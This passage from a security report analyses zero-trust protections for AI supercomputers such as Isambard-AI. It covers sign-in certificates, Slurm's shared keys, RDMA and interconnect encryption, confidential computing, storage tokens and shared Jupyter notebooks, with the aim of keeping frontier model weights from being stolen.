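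The separation protects less against someone who steals both the certificate and the private key. Clifton saves a single certificate file and lists the projects it covers, so the thief could apparently log in to all of them. A stricter design would issue one certificate per project, but people who move between projects during the day would have to sign in more often.

Projects also limit how long access lasts. Each has a lead, a start and end date, and a computing quota. The lead invites members individually and confirms that each account belongs to the person invited, since a stranger would be using the project's quota. Every user needs an email address from an employer or institution, which accepts liability for what the user does. BriCS explains in its FAQ that a graduate who has left the university can't keep the account.

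BriCS can require a second factor, but it relies on each university for much of the identity check, including issuing accounts carefully and closing them promptly. If a university is slow to close accounts, its former students may keep getting certificates until the project lead removes them or the project ends.

### Administrators and cut-off switches

Administrators sign in separately from researchers. Their accounts are in Amazon's cloud, AWS, and are not connected to the university logins that researchers use. An administrator signs in with a hardware key, a physical device that is very hard to copy or phish, and opens an encrypted tunnel to the management side of the system. Each role gives access to particular resources for a limited time. A stolen researcher password therefore can't be used to reach the administrative tools, even if the researcher is also an administrator.

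No single account has global administrator rights. This reduces, but probably doesn't eliminate, the risk that someone who can edit the access rules will abuse them. Somebody has to assign the administrator roles, and a person who controlled the AWS accounts could presumably acquire several in turn, although the off-site logs would record this.

People outside the Isambard team manage the switches that can cut the system off. Williams and Alam planned to send logs from all systems to an off-site security centre and then to the university's monitoring system, which would operate a network kill switch. An intruder who controlled the whole cluster, including administrator accounts, still couldn't disable the switch or erase the copies of the logs. However, someone who knows little about the cluster can take a national service offline, perhaps over a false alarm. A switch that cuts only the network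 would leave jobs running on the GPUs until somebody stopped them.

### How it measures up to the seven tenets

The designers set out to follow NIST's tenets. Judged on what they and BriCS have published, the result is uneven.

| Tenet | Isambard-AI | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything is a resource | Projects, notebooks and management systems have their own access rules | Met |
| 2. All communication is secure | SSH, web and tunnel encryption protect the way in; encryption of the interconnect and the file system remains open | Met in part |
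| 3. Access by session, with least privilege | Separate account for each project, but one certificate for 12 hours and apparently for all projects | Met in part |
| 4. Dynamic policy | The portal checks project membership before each certificate; the condition of the laptop remains open | Met in part |
| 5. Monitoring of all assets | Logs come from the operator's systems but not from users' laptops | Met in part |
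| 6. Strict checks, repeated | Multi-factor sign-in for each certificate, with few automatic checks in between | Met in part |
| 7. Collecting information to improve security | Central, off-site logging | Met in design |

The missing device check probably matters most for stolen accounts. BriCS's instructions let people create an SSH key on their own computer without requiring patches, disk encryption or security software. Malware on that computer could copy the key and certificate and use both elsewhere until the certificate expires. It could also remain there until the researcher signs in again, so the 12-hour limit would hardly help.

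BriCS could hardly copy Google's solution, because it assumes that one company owns all the laptops and can install software on them. Isambard is closer to NIST's resource portal model, which has a limited view of the device. BriCS might ask each university to vouch for its researchers' laptops as it does for their identities. But BriCS would then have to trust 43 or more device inventories, and Google had trouble with a single inventory of its own.

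The sign-in system cannot encrypt traffic on the interconnect or to the file system. A researcher may connect over an encrypted link and then start a job whose traffic crosses the cluster unencrypted.

### Roles in the tokens

Once a person has signed in, Isambard's services rely on tokens, which are short-lived signed statements of who the person is and which roles they hold. Relying heavily on roles might seem to break NIST's rule about granting privileges individually.

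How close a role comes to an individual grant depends on how broad the role is. "Member of this project" is a narrow role on Isambard and comes close, because the project lead invites each member by name and the role ends with the project. Within a project, though, the published design has few distinctions between members, so a student who only needs to read the results may get the same access as the person training the model. This does little harm in a five-person university project, but a laboratory that treated its main training run as one project might give a hundred people the same access to its most valuable checkpoints.

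### What the designers found hard, and what came later

The designers admitted in 2024 that the segmentation was confusing, that they weren't sure how well the design would scale, and that many of its tools were unfamiliar to supercomputing staff. The confusing segmentation and unfamiliar tools are also security problems, because an administrator who doesn't understand the zones is more likely to open a path between them by mistake.

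Later figures partly resolve the doubt about scale. The full machine supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. If they all signed in on the same day, Conch would sign only about 4,000 certificates, a small load for one server. The portal now creates accounts, storage and permissions within seconds of a project's approval. A mistaken approval takes effect just as fast, and nobody has published figures on how often approvals are mistaken.

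There is much less evidence about security. In April 2024, Williams and Alam still listed incident response, asset monitoring and penetration testing, in which authorised experts try to break in, as work in progress. BriCS doesn't appear to have published a security assessment of the full machine since then. The government-commissioned evaluation was positive about the speed of the set-up and the benefits to users, but Salmon's account of it doesn't mention security. An ordinary certification might not show whether the machine is secure either. Jisc's *Beyond certification*, a case study of a supercomputing centre in Northern Ireland, describes an environment where common tools such as anti-virus software can't run and recognised security certifications don't apply.

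The closest thing to a public test concerns a newer service on the same machine. In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe trying to keep different users' containers apart on Isambard's interconnect. In what they call a preliminary penetration test, they gave a third container the identifiers of a connection between two others and tried to listen in, but failed. However, they acknowledge that programs using the interconnect run with broad privileges, which leaves a large attack surface and undermines the isolation. Part of the demand for this service comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers want to run models in isolation.

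### What a private laboratory could copy

A private laboratory could adopt much of the sign-in path unchanged. Clifton and Conch are open source, and the University of Bristol reports that other organisations already use them. Short-lived certificates, an account for each project, a separate route for administrators and a cut-off switch that administrators don't control don't depend on who the users are.

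The laboratory could also fix the largest gap more easily than BriCS can, because it employs its researchers and owns their laptops. It could run Isambard's SSH login inside Google's outer connection, so that the jump host accepts a valid certificate only from a healthy company laptop. A thief who copied the key and certificate to another computer then couldn't log in. Malware working through the researcher's own laptop would still get in until the inventory listed the laptop as infected. If the laboratory connected a personnel system to the portal, it could block new certificates within minutes of someone's departure, and it wouldn't need an identity broker for its own staff.

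The laboratory could also cut the certificates' lifetime from 12 hours to one, so that a thief could use a stolen certificate for at most an hour. Researchers would then have to sign in many times a day unless their laptops renewed the certificates automatically. Malware on a laptop could exploit automatic renewal too, so the laboratory would probably want to require a touch of a hardware key for the most sensitive projects.

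Isambard and a frontier AI laboratory face different threats. Isambard serves open academic research and handles only OFFICIAL material, the lowest of the UK government's three classification tiers. Its designers had to keep thousands of outside users productive, and they accepted a jump host on the internet and administrator accounts in a commercial cloud. Thiergart and colleagues rule out both for a laboratory that expects a determined state to try to steal its model weights. In their draft, remote offices join the isolated network through encrypted links between approved facilities, so a researcher could sign in from an office in San Francisco but not from home. The project list and the certificate authority could still run inside such a network, but the identity broker and the cloud-based administrator accounts would need replacements that work without an outside connection.

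## Jobs, network traffic and files inside the cluster

A researcher who reaches the login node has passed all the sign-in checks, but the work itself happens on other machines. Take the job from earlier, 64 GPUs for six hours, and suppose each node holds eight GPUs. On a cluster that uses the job scheduler Slurm and PyTorch, a software library for training models, the job starts roughly like this:

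1. The researcher submits the job. A small program on the login node attaches a sealed statement of which user account sent it.
2. Slurm's controller checks the statement, the account's limits and the queue, and picks eight free nodes.
3. Slurm issues a credential for the job. Each node checks it and starts the researcher's processes, usually one per GPU, under the researcher's account.
4. The 64 processes have to find one another. One of them opens a small directory on the ordinary network, and the others connect to it and exchange addresses.
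5. The processes use these addresses to set up direct links between their network cards.
6. The GPUs exchange partial results over the links until the job ends.

In NIST's terms, Slurm's controller acts as the policy engine in step 2, and Slurm acts as the policy administrator in step 3. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft set of NIST security controls for supercomputers, would let users reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. Many Slurm clusters enforce this with a module that rejects SSH connections from anyone who has no job on the node. In a default installation, though, nothing authorises the connections in steps 4 to 6.

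### Why the network can't check every message

On an office network, a program passes each message to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which applies the firewall rules and sends the message on. This takes time, so large training jobs use remote direct memory access (RDMA). A process registers a region of memory with the network card and receives a number called a remote key. A process on another node with a connection and the right key can then read or write that region through the two cards, without involving the kernel or the processor at the other end. The region can be in GPU memory, so data can travel directly from one GPU to another.

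The kernel helps set up the connection, but the traffic then bypasses it. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) warns that these transfers may lose the kernel's protections. It adds that the speed, novelty and complexity of the hardware can make suspicious activity hard to detect.

A policy engine can't fill this gap by approving each packet. Consider a link that runs at 400 gigabits per second and sends packets with 4,096 bytes of data each. Ignoring packet headers,

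400,000,000,000 ÷ (4,096 × 8) ≈ 12.2 million packets per second,

or one packet every 82 nanoseconds. A policy check that takes one millisecond therefore lasts about 12,200 packet times.

The network card could in principle hold packets while it waited for the policy engine's decisions, but it would have to store 50 megabytes for each millisecond of delay. The policy engine would still have to answer 12.2 million requests a second for that one link, or about 780 million a second in total if each of the 64 GPUs has its own link. Checking one-megabyte messages instead of packets reduces the total to 3.2 million requests a second for the job, which is still far too many for a system that consults device records and behaviour logs. GPUs in a training job also tend to wait for the slowest exchange, so one late decision could leave all 64 idle.

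A single access decision at the start adds almost no time to a six-hour job. The sensible design makes that decision when the job receives its nodes and keys, and has hardware enforce it from then on. The policy engine can still review the decision in the background, perhaps every minute, and withdraw the keys if the researcher's account starts to look compromised.

But a link at this speed can carry 3 terabytes in a minute, which may be enough for a frontier model's checkpoint. A review every minute would shorten an intruder's stay but would not reliably stop them from copying the checkpoint to another node. Separate limits on outgoing data are needed to keep that copy inside the cluster.

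### What Slurm, PyTorch and InfiniBand assume

Slurm commonly uses MUNGE, a small authentication program, to create the sealed statement in step 1. MUNGE seals the user's numeric user ID with a secret key, and any machine with the same key can verify it. The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, tells administrators to make sure every node has the same key.

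The same key both creates and verifies these statements. An ordinary user's program can't read it, but an intruder who gains root, the full administrator privilege on a Linux machine, on a single node can read it and write a statement in any researcher's name. Other machines in the cluster will accept that statement, which makes lateral movement very easy. SP 800-223 (Guo et al.) makes the broader point that root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster, depending on its configuration.

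Replacing MUNGE with Slurm's own authentication plugin, available since version 23.11, doesn't remove the problem. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* says that all hosts must share a cryptographic key for this plugin too, and the documentation that Debian distributes with Slurm 25.11.2 has the same requirement.

According to PyTorch's security policy, its distributed-training features are only for internal communication and, for performance reasons, include no authorisation and send messages unencrypted. These features include the directory in step 4. Anyone who can reach them over the network can run code with the privileges of the person who started the job. Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs over many machines, is also designed for a trusted network.

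On InfiniBand, a common type of interconnect, partition keys divide the machines into groups. Each packet carries a 16-bit key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and one marks full or limited membership. A central program called the subnet manager assigns each network card to its partitions, and the card drops packets with other keys. Two limited members can't communicate with each other, which is useful when many machines need the same storage server but don't need to exchange data directly.

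A partition key travels unencrypted and is not a secret, despite its name. The scheme depends on network cards behaving correctly and on a well-protected subnet manager. The remote keys that guard memory regions also have weaknesses. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) attacked InfiniBand-style RDMA from inside the network and from ordinary hosts. They injected packets into other machines' connections and accessed memory without permission, partly because some cards issued predictable keys.

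These choices made sense on machines where speed came first and the operator controlled who got in. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) note in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* that supercomputer designers typically build a trusted domain, where programs run at close to the hardware's full speed, rather than designing for zero trust. An intruder with one researcher's account is inside that domain.

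### Separating one job from another

The most direct remedy is to give each job its own network segment. When Slurm assigns the eight nodes, it could also have the network put their cards in a new partition and remove the partition when the job ends. On HPE's Slingshot network, which Isambard-AI uses, Slurm can already give each job its own virtual network identifier. The cards enforce this separation on every packet at full speed, so the traffic doesn't pass through the policy engine.

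Job segments are simplest when each job has its nodes to itself. If two jobs share a node, they may also share its network card, and the card and its driver software then have to keep their traffic separate. A laboratory can avoid this by reserving whole nodes, but an experiment that needs one GPU would then leave the other seven on an eight-GPU node idle.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, developed a firewall for traffic on the ordinary network, described in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016). When a program opens a connection to another node, the firewall holds the first packet and identifies which users own the programs at the two ends. It allows the connection if they are the same user, or if the owner of the receiving program has opened it to a group that includes the other user. Later packets on that connection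 pass without another check.

This closes much of the gap in PyTorch, because a stranger's program can no longer reach the directory in step 4. The check adds little time because it happens once per connection. Connecting all 64 processes to one another would take 2,016 connections. If each check took a millisecond and they ran one after another, they would take about two seconds out of six hours.

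The firewall doesn't inspect RDMA traffic. It can still prevent many RDMA links between different users, because programs often exchange the necessary addresses over an ordinary connection first, but a program that uses the interconnect's own set-up method bypasses the firewall. The firewall also doesn't distinguish between one user's jobs, so a malicious software library that takes over a researcher's small test job can connect to the same researcher's main training run.

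A workload identity can distinguish these two jobs. It is a verifiable, usually short-lived credential that belongs to a program or job rather than a person. SPIFFE, a set of open standards, defines one common form. SPIRE, software that implements these standards, runs an agent on each node. The agent proves which machine it is running on, inspects the program requesting an identity, for instance by checking its user account, and then gives the program a certificate. On a cluster, the certificate could name the job and its project, and the storage server and experiment tracker could use that information to decide whether to grant access.

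Short-lived certificates would also deal with permissions that remain after the reason for granting them has ended. If a six-week training run has to renew a one-hour certificate, the policy engine can check 1,008 times whether the researcher still works on the project. An intruder with root on one node could steal the identities of the jobs on that node but, unlike the holder of a MUNGE key, couldn't create identities for jobs elsewhere.

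Short-lived certificates make every job depend on the service that issues them. If that service fails for more than an hour, every job loses access to storage. A laboratory could reduce this risk for its longest runs by issuing them 24-hour certificates, but a stolen certificate would then stay useful for longer.

### Encrypting the interconnect

Segments determine which cards may exchange data, but it takes encryption to hide that data from someone who has compromised a switch or tapped a cable. The processor would struggle to encrypt 400 gigabits a second, so the network card has to do it.

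IPsec, a standard way of encrypting network traffic, adds about 34 bytes to each packet when used with a common cipher. That is less than 1 per cent for a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data. The main obstacles are the delay in each exchange, cards that lack the necessary circuits, and the work of managing keys. If every pair of GPUs needed its own key, a job with 64 GPUs would need 2,016 keys and a job with 10,000 would need almost 50 million.

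The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group adapting Ethernet for AI and supercomputing, included an optional security layer in the specification it published in June 2025. This layer groups network cards that work together into a secure domain. The cards derive their encryption keys from a shared domain key, so they don't have to store a separate secret for each partner. If the scheduler creates one domain per job, outsiders can't read the job's traffic or forge messages in it.

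Protection is much weaker inside the domain. A compromised card that holds the domain key could in principle derive the other members' keys. This risk seems acceptable for most training jobs, because the GPUs are exchanging parts of the same model and an intruder on one of them already has access to some of it.

In the 2025 draft of NIST's overlay, Guo and colleagues say that encrypting traffic inside the cluster "may not be practical at this time", though better hardware and software could change that. They suggest using private networks that outsiders can't reach instead. This is reasonable for old hardware, but it brings back the assumption that traffic is safe because of where it travels. A laboratory buying a new cluster has less excuse for leaving traffic unencrypted, since it can require encryption and measure the slowdown on its own training jobs before accepting the machines.

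### Confidential computing

Network encryption leaves data readable in each node's memory. Confidential computing protects it there by having the processor encrypt a program's memory or otherwise isolate it from the rest of the machine, so even an administrator with root access shouldn't be able to read it. Newer GPUs offer a similar protected mode.

The scheme depends on attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and loaded software. A key server compares the report with a list of approved configurations and releases the key to the model weights only if it matches one. In zero-trust terms, this is a device check on the GPU node, and it is much stronger than looking the node up in an inventory.

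OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for GPUs that decrypt model weights themselves, so that the weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. A company could also encrypt the weights so that only particular GPUs could decrypt them. Someone who broke into the storage system or the host machine would then find only encrypted weights. OpenAI presented this as a goal for the industry, gave no measurements, and warned that the technology was still young and unlikely to be flawless.

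The slowdown from the GPUs' protected mode depends heavily on whether they are running a finished model or training one together. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs reduced the number of words a model could process per second by 4 to 8 per cent, and that the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. During inference on one GPU, the weights are loaded once and stay there, so only the prompts, the answers and some control messages have to pass through the encrypted channel after that.

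In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran training jobs on four GPUs in protected mode. Each training step took on average 8 times as long as it did without protection, and 41.6 times as long for the worst-affected model. At the average rate, a job that takes six hours without protection would take two days.

Much of this comes from how the GPUs combine their results. In this set-up, each GPU trains on different data and then shares its gradients, the proposed corrections to the weights, by passing pieces around a ring. With *N* GPUs, this takes 2(*N* − 1) rounds, or 6 for four GPUs and 126 for 64. In every round, the sender encrypts its piece and the receiver decrypts and verifies it, because the data has left the protected chip.

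The factor of 8 slowdown may not be permanent. NVIDIA says that its later Blackwell GPUs protect the links between GPUs in hardware and run nearly as fast as unprotected GPUs. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it doesn't cover traffic that leaves the group of GPUs for the wider cluster. For now, the evidence for confidential computing is much stronger for inference than for large training runs.

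Attestation has also failed against attackers with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a cheap device to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make a machine appear to have protections it lacks. On AMD machines, the researchers extracted keys from software running inside protected virtual machines, but not the key that signs the reports. A laboratory still needs locked server rooms and guards, even if its weights are always encrypted outside the GPU.

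The protected mode also does not restrict the job itself. If the laboratory authorises a researcher's program to load the weights, and the program contains a malicious library, the hardware will protect that library along with the rest of the program.

### Files on shared storage

Most clusters keep datasets and checkpoints on a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of processes can read and write at once. Every node attaches, or mounts, this file system and uses it much like a local disk. Each file has an owner and a group, and its permissions determine who may read or change it.

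The node's own operating system usually enforces these permissions. SP 800-223 warns that a rogue machine able to mount the file system has complete control of all the data on it, and that file permissions and local operating system rules are often the only barrier between users. In NIST's general design, the strongest arrangement puts a gateway directly in front of each resource. Here the enforcement point is on the machine that runs the researcher's code, so an intruder who takes over the node also takes over the enforcement point.

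Permissions also follow people, not jobs, so an evaluation script that needs one checkpoint runs with access to everything else its owner can open.

Separate accounts for each project, as on Isambard-AI, limit access to one project and need very little new machinery. However, all jobs within a project still have the same rights, and anyone with root access to a node may be able to act as any account.

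A storage token for each job would limit access more narrowly. When the job starts, the policy engine could issue a temporary token that only allows it to read one checkpoint and write to one output folder. The storage server would check the token, so access would no longer depend on the node's operating system. This suits object storage, in which programs request each file over the network with a credential. An ordinary mounted file system couldn't use the token, so the laboratory would need to put a gateway in front of it or change its training code.

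Keeping files encrypted until they reach the GPU node protects them from the people who run the storage. SP 800-223 points out that encrypting a whole file system with one scheme doesn't separate its users from one another. Giving each user or group its own key does separate them, and an administrator without the key can't read the files. The laboratory could release a project's key only to an approved job on a node that has passed attestation. But anyone who can delete the encrypted files can still destroy months of work, and losing the key has the same effect.

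| Arrangement | A malicious library in one job can read | Root on one node may be able to read | A storage administrator can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account per person | All of that person's projects | The whole store | The whole store |
| One account per project | That project | The whole store | The whole store |
| One token per job, checked by the storage server | The files named in the token | The files named in tokens on that node | The whole store |
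| Encryption up to the node, one key per project | The files that the job's key opens and its permissions allow | The files that keys on that node open | Encrypted files only |

A laboratory will probably want different arrangements for different data. Project accounts may be enough for public datasets and small experiments. For the most valuable checkpoints, tokens and encryption work well together, because tokens limit what a job may request and encryption makes files copied from the storage servers useless.

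A training job must write new checkpoints and read the latest one back after a crash, but it rarely needs to read older ones. A token limited to these permissions would stop an attacker inside the job from reading older checkpoints, but the attacker could still steal the model by copying the latest one.

### NIST's advice for clusters

NIST has two publications about securing supercomputers. SP 800-223, from February 2024, divides a system into four zones for access, management, computing and data storage. According to HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023), NIST adapted this model from security measures at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. SP 800-223 strongly recommends several physically separate networks, so that traffic from the tools that configure machines doesn't share cables with researchers' traffic. Guo and colleagues wrote it as a conceptual guide,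 not a list of requirements.

SP 800-234 is more specific. It adapts 60 security controls from NIST's standard list for moderately sensitive systems for use on supercomputers. The final version is dated 4 May 2026, according to NIST's release notice, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026). Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) list protecting AI models among the purposes of SP 800-234. The May 2025 draft shows how far the advice for clusters departs from *Zero Trust Architecture*, though the final wording may differ.

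| Subject | Zero trust architecture (SP 800-207) | Draft overlay for clusters (SP 800-234) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to machines | Access to one resource doesn't carry over to another | Users reach only the nodes the scheduler assigned |
| Traffic | Secure all of it, wherever it travels | Encryption inside the cluster may be impractical |
| Repeated sign-in | Check again when policy calls for it | Operators often set the interval "to infinity" |
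| Records | Collect as much information as possible | Give computing and storage a lower priority than management and access |

The two documents agree most closely on access to machines. A job is a natural session because it has an owner, a list of machines and an end. The draft requires multi-factor authentication on entry, after which the same person can move between nodes without repeating it.

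The draft and *Zero Trust Architecture* differ most on repeated sign-in. The draft opposes it for practical reasons, since a training run could stop overnight if its owner isn't awake to touch a hardware key. That objection applies only to sign-in by people. A job that renews its own workload identity every hour passes the repeated check that *Zero Trust Architecture* calls for, without any action from its owner.

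Giving low priority to records from the computing zone is harder to defend in an AI laboratory, because a theft of weights would probably involve storage and compute nodes. If the laboratory trims those nodes' logs too far, it may never learn which job read the checkpoint. Guo and colleagues are right to worry that thousands of nodes will each log the same event and slow the system down, but the laboratory could limit the volume by keeping one record for each file a job opens and discarding the details of individual reads.

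Long jobs also delay security patches. According to the draft, a job may run past the organisation's deadline for installing them. The node then falls out of compliance while it holds the company's most sensitive data. A rule that disconnects unpatched laptops would be hard to apply here, because disconnecting one node can halt the whole run. The laboratory could save a checkpoint, patch the nodes and restart the job, which uses computing time but wastes much less than losing the run would.

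A frontier laboratory should treat the overlay as a minimum. It starts from controls for moderate sensitivity, and the draft says a cluster shared by several separate tenants may need its own overlay, built on this one.

### One trust zone per job

A running job is an implicit trust zone, where zero trust largely does not apply. The 64 processes accept one another's messages, read one another's registered memory and, if they use PyTorch's standard tools, could run code on one another's nodes. The draft overlay allows this and classifies connections between a job's authorised processes as internal.

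This doesn't contradict *Zero Trust Architecture*, which allows such zones and recommends keeping them as small as possible. A well-built cluster is therefore better described as a set of small trust zones, one for each job, than as zero trust throughout. This description is also more useful to the people building the cluster, because it shows that the checks belong at each job's edges: the scheduler that creates the job, the network cards that surround it and the servers that give it files.

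Many existing clusters don't meet even that description. Their job isolation stops ordinary users, but an intruder with root on one node can forge credentials with the shared Slurm key and may be able to read the whole file system, so the entire cluster is a single trust zone for that attacker. I would fix these two problems before encrypting the interconnect, since an attacker who can impersonate any researcher has little need to intercept network traffic.

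For a laboratory with a limited budget, the first steps would be to replace the shared key and move file checks to the storage servers.

The zone also has to end when the job does. SP 800-223 recommends cleaning nodes between jobs because data can remain in ordinary and GPU memory. Its examples include resetting the GPUs, checking the firmware and rebooting. A full clean lasting five minutes would add little more than 1 per cent to a six-hour job, but would take up a third of the node's time if each experiment lasted ten minutes. A laboratory might reset the GPUs after every job and reboot only when a node passes from one project to another.

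Small zones help least with the main training run of a frontier model, which is the most important job on the cluster. The run may occupy most of the cluster for weeks, with dozens of engineers working on it, so a zone around it is hardly smaller than the old perimeter. The zone still separates the run from hundreds of small experiments and their hastily installed libraries. Within the run, the laboratory has to rely on reviewing code before it enters and limiting what can leave.

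## Shared notebooks

A laboratory can't review a notebook's code before it enters the cluster, because the researcher writes the code while the job is already running.

A notebook has three parts. The page in the browser shows cells, boxes that each hold a few lines of code with the results underneath. A server on the cluster saves the notebook file and passes code from the page to the kernel. The kernel, which is unrelated to the operating system's kernel, is a long-running process that runs whatever code it receives and keeps the results in memory. If the first cell takes ten minutes to load a dataset, the kernel still holds it an hour later, and the next cell can use it at once.

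The kernel normally runs under its owner's account, so code in a cell can read, change or delete any file the owner can. Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, also usually offers a command line in the same browser window. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, calls the notebook "a backdoor into the user's account" from the standpoint of the centre's policies. The centre built a proxy that encrypts the connection and checks a token before a browser can reach the notebook, but the proxy does not restrict what the kernel does after that.

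### From a web address to a compute node

Isambard-AI has a route to notebooks that needs only a browser. Alam and colleagues describe its design, and two later guides, BriCS's *JupyterHub* and MyAccessID UK's *Federated IAM Using Keycloak and MyAccessID*, add details of the current service. A login goes like this:

1. The researcher opens the notebook address, which leads to a service in a public cloud and from there to the identity broker's login page.
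2. The researcher signs in and the broker checks project membership in the portal, as for an SSH login. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute use the institute's own login system.
3. The broker issues a time-limited token that records what the person may access, and the system attaches it to the browser's request.
4. The request reaches the cluster through a reverse tunnel. Software on the cluster's side opens this connection outwards to the cloud service, and the browser's traffic comes back along it, so the notebook service needs no opening to the internet.
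5. A program on the login node checks the token with the broker.
6. The researcher chooses one project, a time limit and up to four GPUs.
7. Slurm starts the notebook server on a compute node, under the researcher's account for that project and with that project's storage.

At a conference for research software engineers in September 2024, 45 trainees logged in to notebooks and ran them simultaneously. Alam and colleagues report that people liked the experience, except for some who knew only traditional clusters. The test showed that the access route could handle that many users at once, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a token were stolen.

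The checks on the researcher stop at step 7, and the running session, like any other job, is an implicit trust zone. A cell that copies every file in the project reaches the kernel through the same approved connection as a cell that draws a graph, and file permissions, which still apply, allow both.

Alam and colleagues adopt NIST's rule that a request for a new resource should trigger a new check. In the published notebook workflow, however, the researcher picks a project and gets access to all of its storage, so opening another file in the same project apparently triggers no new check.

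When code in a notebook requests a file, checking again at the server that holds the file is more practical than inspecting each cell before it runs, because a single line can call a library containing thousands more.

### Kernels that outlive the login

JupyterHub starts and manages notebooks for many users, on Isambard-AI and elsewhere. When someone logs in, their browser receives a cookie, a piece of data it later presents as proof of the login. The cookie lasts 14 days by default, according to JupyterHub's *Configuration Reference*, and logging out doesn't necessarily invalidate it. In the forum thread *Question Regarding Server-Side Behavior after Logout*, a user found that a copied cookie still worked after logout. Someone explained in reply that the hub accepts a cookie until it reaches its maximum age. A thief who copied one on the first day could therefore use it for nearly two weeks.

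The kernel has a separate lifetime. The Littlest JupyterHub, a version for a single machine, stops notebook servers that have been idle for more than an hour, but active servers have no maximum age by default, according to its documentation page *Culling idle notebook servers*. A cell that runs for three weeks can keep its server running the whole time, even if the company dismisses the notebook's owner on the second day.

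The Littlest JupyterHub's *Security Considerations* warns that removing a person from the hub leaves their Unix account on the machine, and that the account may still give them access until an administrator deletes it.

The remedy is to end the login, the kernel and its permissions together. Isambard's time limit does part of this by ending a session without warning, even if the kernel is busy. *Cull resources*, from 2i2c, a non-profit that runs notebook hubs for researchers, gives example settings that stop a server after 30 minutes of inactivity, or after 12 hours even if it is still active. A laboratory could set the cookie and any storage tokens to expire when the session does.

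It could also check the person's status every few minutes. The forum thread *How to force re-login for users* describes a hub where a direct link opened a running notebook without asking for a new login, and a reply points to a JupyterHub function for renewing or withdrawing a login. Withdrawing the login should also stop the kernel, because code keeps running when nobody has the page open.

Researchers lose whatever is in memory when an idle kernel is shut down. 2i2c normally ends kernels that have been idle for an hour or more. If a computation finishes at 3:00 a.m., the kernel and any unsaved results could be gone soon after 4:00. Researchers can write results to disk in the last cell or submit long work as an ordinary job, but they have to remember to do it.

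Jupyter Enterprise Gateway's *Culling idle kernels* describes a more lenient setting that ends idle kernels only if no browser is connected to them. This keeps the kernel running for a user who steps away with the notebook open, but also for an intruder who leaves a browser connected.

### Several people typing into one kernel

Jupyter lets several people edit a notebook together, like a shared document, but a notebook also runs code. JupyterHub's *Real-time collaboration without impersonation* points out that anyone given access to another user's server can run code as that user.

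A researcher with access to a checkpoint might share a notebook session with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague can then run a cell that reads the checkpoint, even though the policy engine never granted them permission, and the storage server will log the read under the researcher's account. If the colleague later leaks the weights, the log will implicate the researcher. A dishonest researcher could also leak the weights and blame a guest.

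JupyterHub disables sharing unless an administrator allows it. Its *Sharing access to user servers* describes invitation codes that several people can use and that expire after a day unless the owner chooses otherwise. *Sharing and Real Time Collaboration*, from EGI, a European federation of computing centres, sets a one-hour limit for its links. These limits apply only to the invitation. Someone who has accepted a JupyterHub code apparently keeps access until somebody revokes it, so the owner has to keep track of who has accepted.

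Sharing also weakens the separation between other users on the hub. JupyterHub's *Security Overview* says the software is designed for modestly sized groups of "semi-trusted" users, and warns that the default configuration doesn't suit untrusted ones. By default, JupyterHub serves all users' notebook pages from one web domain, which browsers treat as a single site. A malicious page from one person's server could therefore act in a visitor's name on the visitor's own server. Normally this risk is limited because only the owner can open pages from a given server, but sharing lets other people open them too.

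JupyterHub can give each user a separate subdomain, and without this setting it does not guarantee that users are protected from one another. Connections between the hub's components are also unencrypted by default. A laboratory worried about insiders should treat its staff as untrusted users and change both settings. Most of the work falls to administrators, who must manage web addresses and certificates for all the subdomains.

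The simplest remedy for the identity problem is to give each person a separate kernel for each project. Two colleagues can still work from the same notebook file, but each runs it separately, so the logs record who did what. Isambard's project accounts are already a step toward this. Separate kernels require more hardware and time. Five people studying a model that fills one GPU would need five GPUs, and each would have to load the model and repeat the earlier steps. They also couldn't all inspect the same result in memory when something went wrong.

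JupyterHub suggests, as an alternative, a collaboration account that belongs to a project rather than a person. Administrators can limit the account to the project's data, and can add or remove members without restarting the hub. This stops guests from borrowing one person's full permissions, but the files they open still appear in the logs under a single name.

Recording who sent each cell would only partly fix this. One person could redefine a function in the kernel's memory so that it also copies a file. When an unsuspecting colleague later ran a cell that used the function, it would copy the file, and the record would name the colleague. A shared kernel is therefore a poor place to open anything that requires a reliable record of individual access.

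### Credentials saved in notebooks

Researchers often need a password or access key to reach a dataset, and the quickest way to supply it is to paste it into a notebook cell. The notebook file then contains the key, and may contain a second copy in its output if a cell printed the key during debugging. Deleting the code doesn't delete the output, and deleting both doesn't remove the key from copies that colleagues already have.

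Some systems avoid pasted keys by putting credentials in environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. JupyterHub's *Authenticators* explains how a hub can encrypt a login token in its database and pass it to the notebook server through an environment variable. The encryption protects the token if someone steals the database, but the token is readable in the running notebook, where a malicious library can read it as easily as the researcher's own code can.

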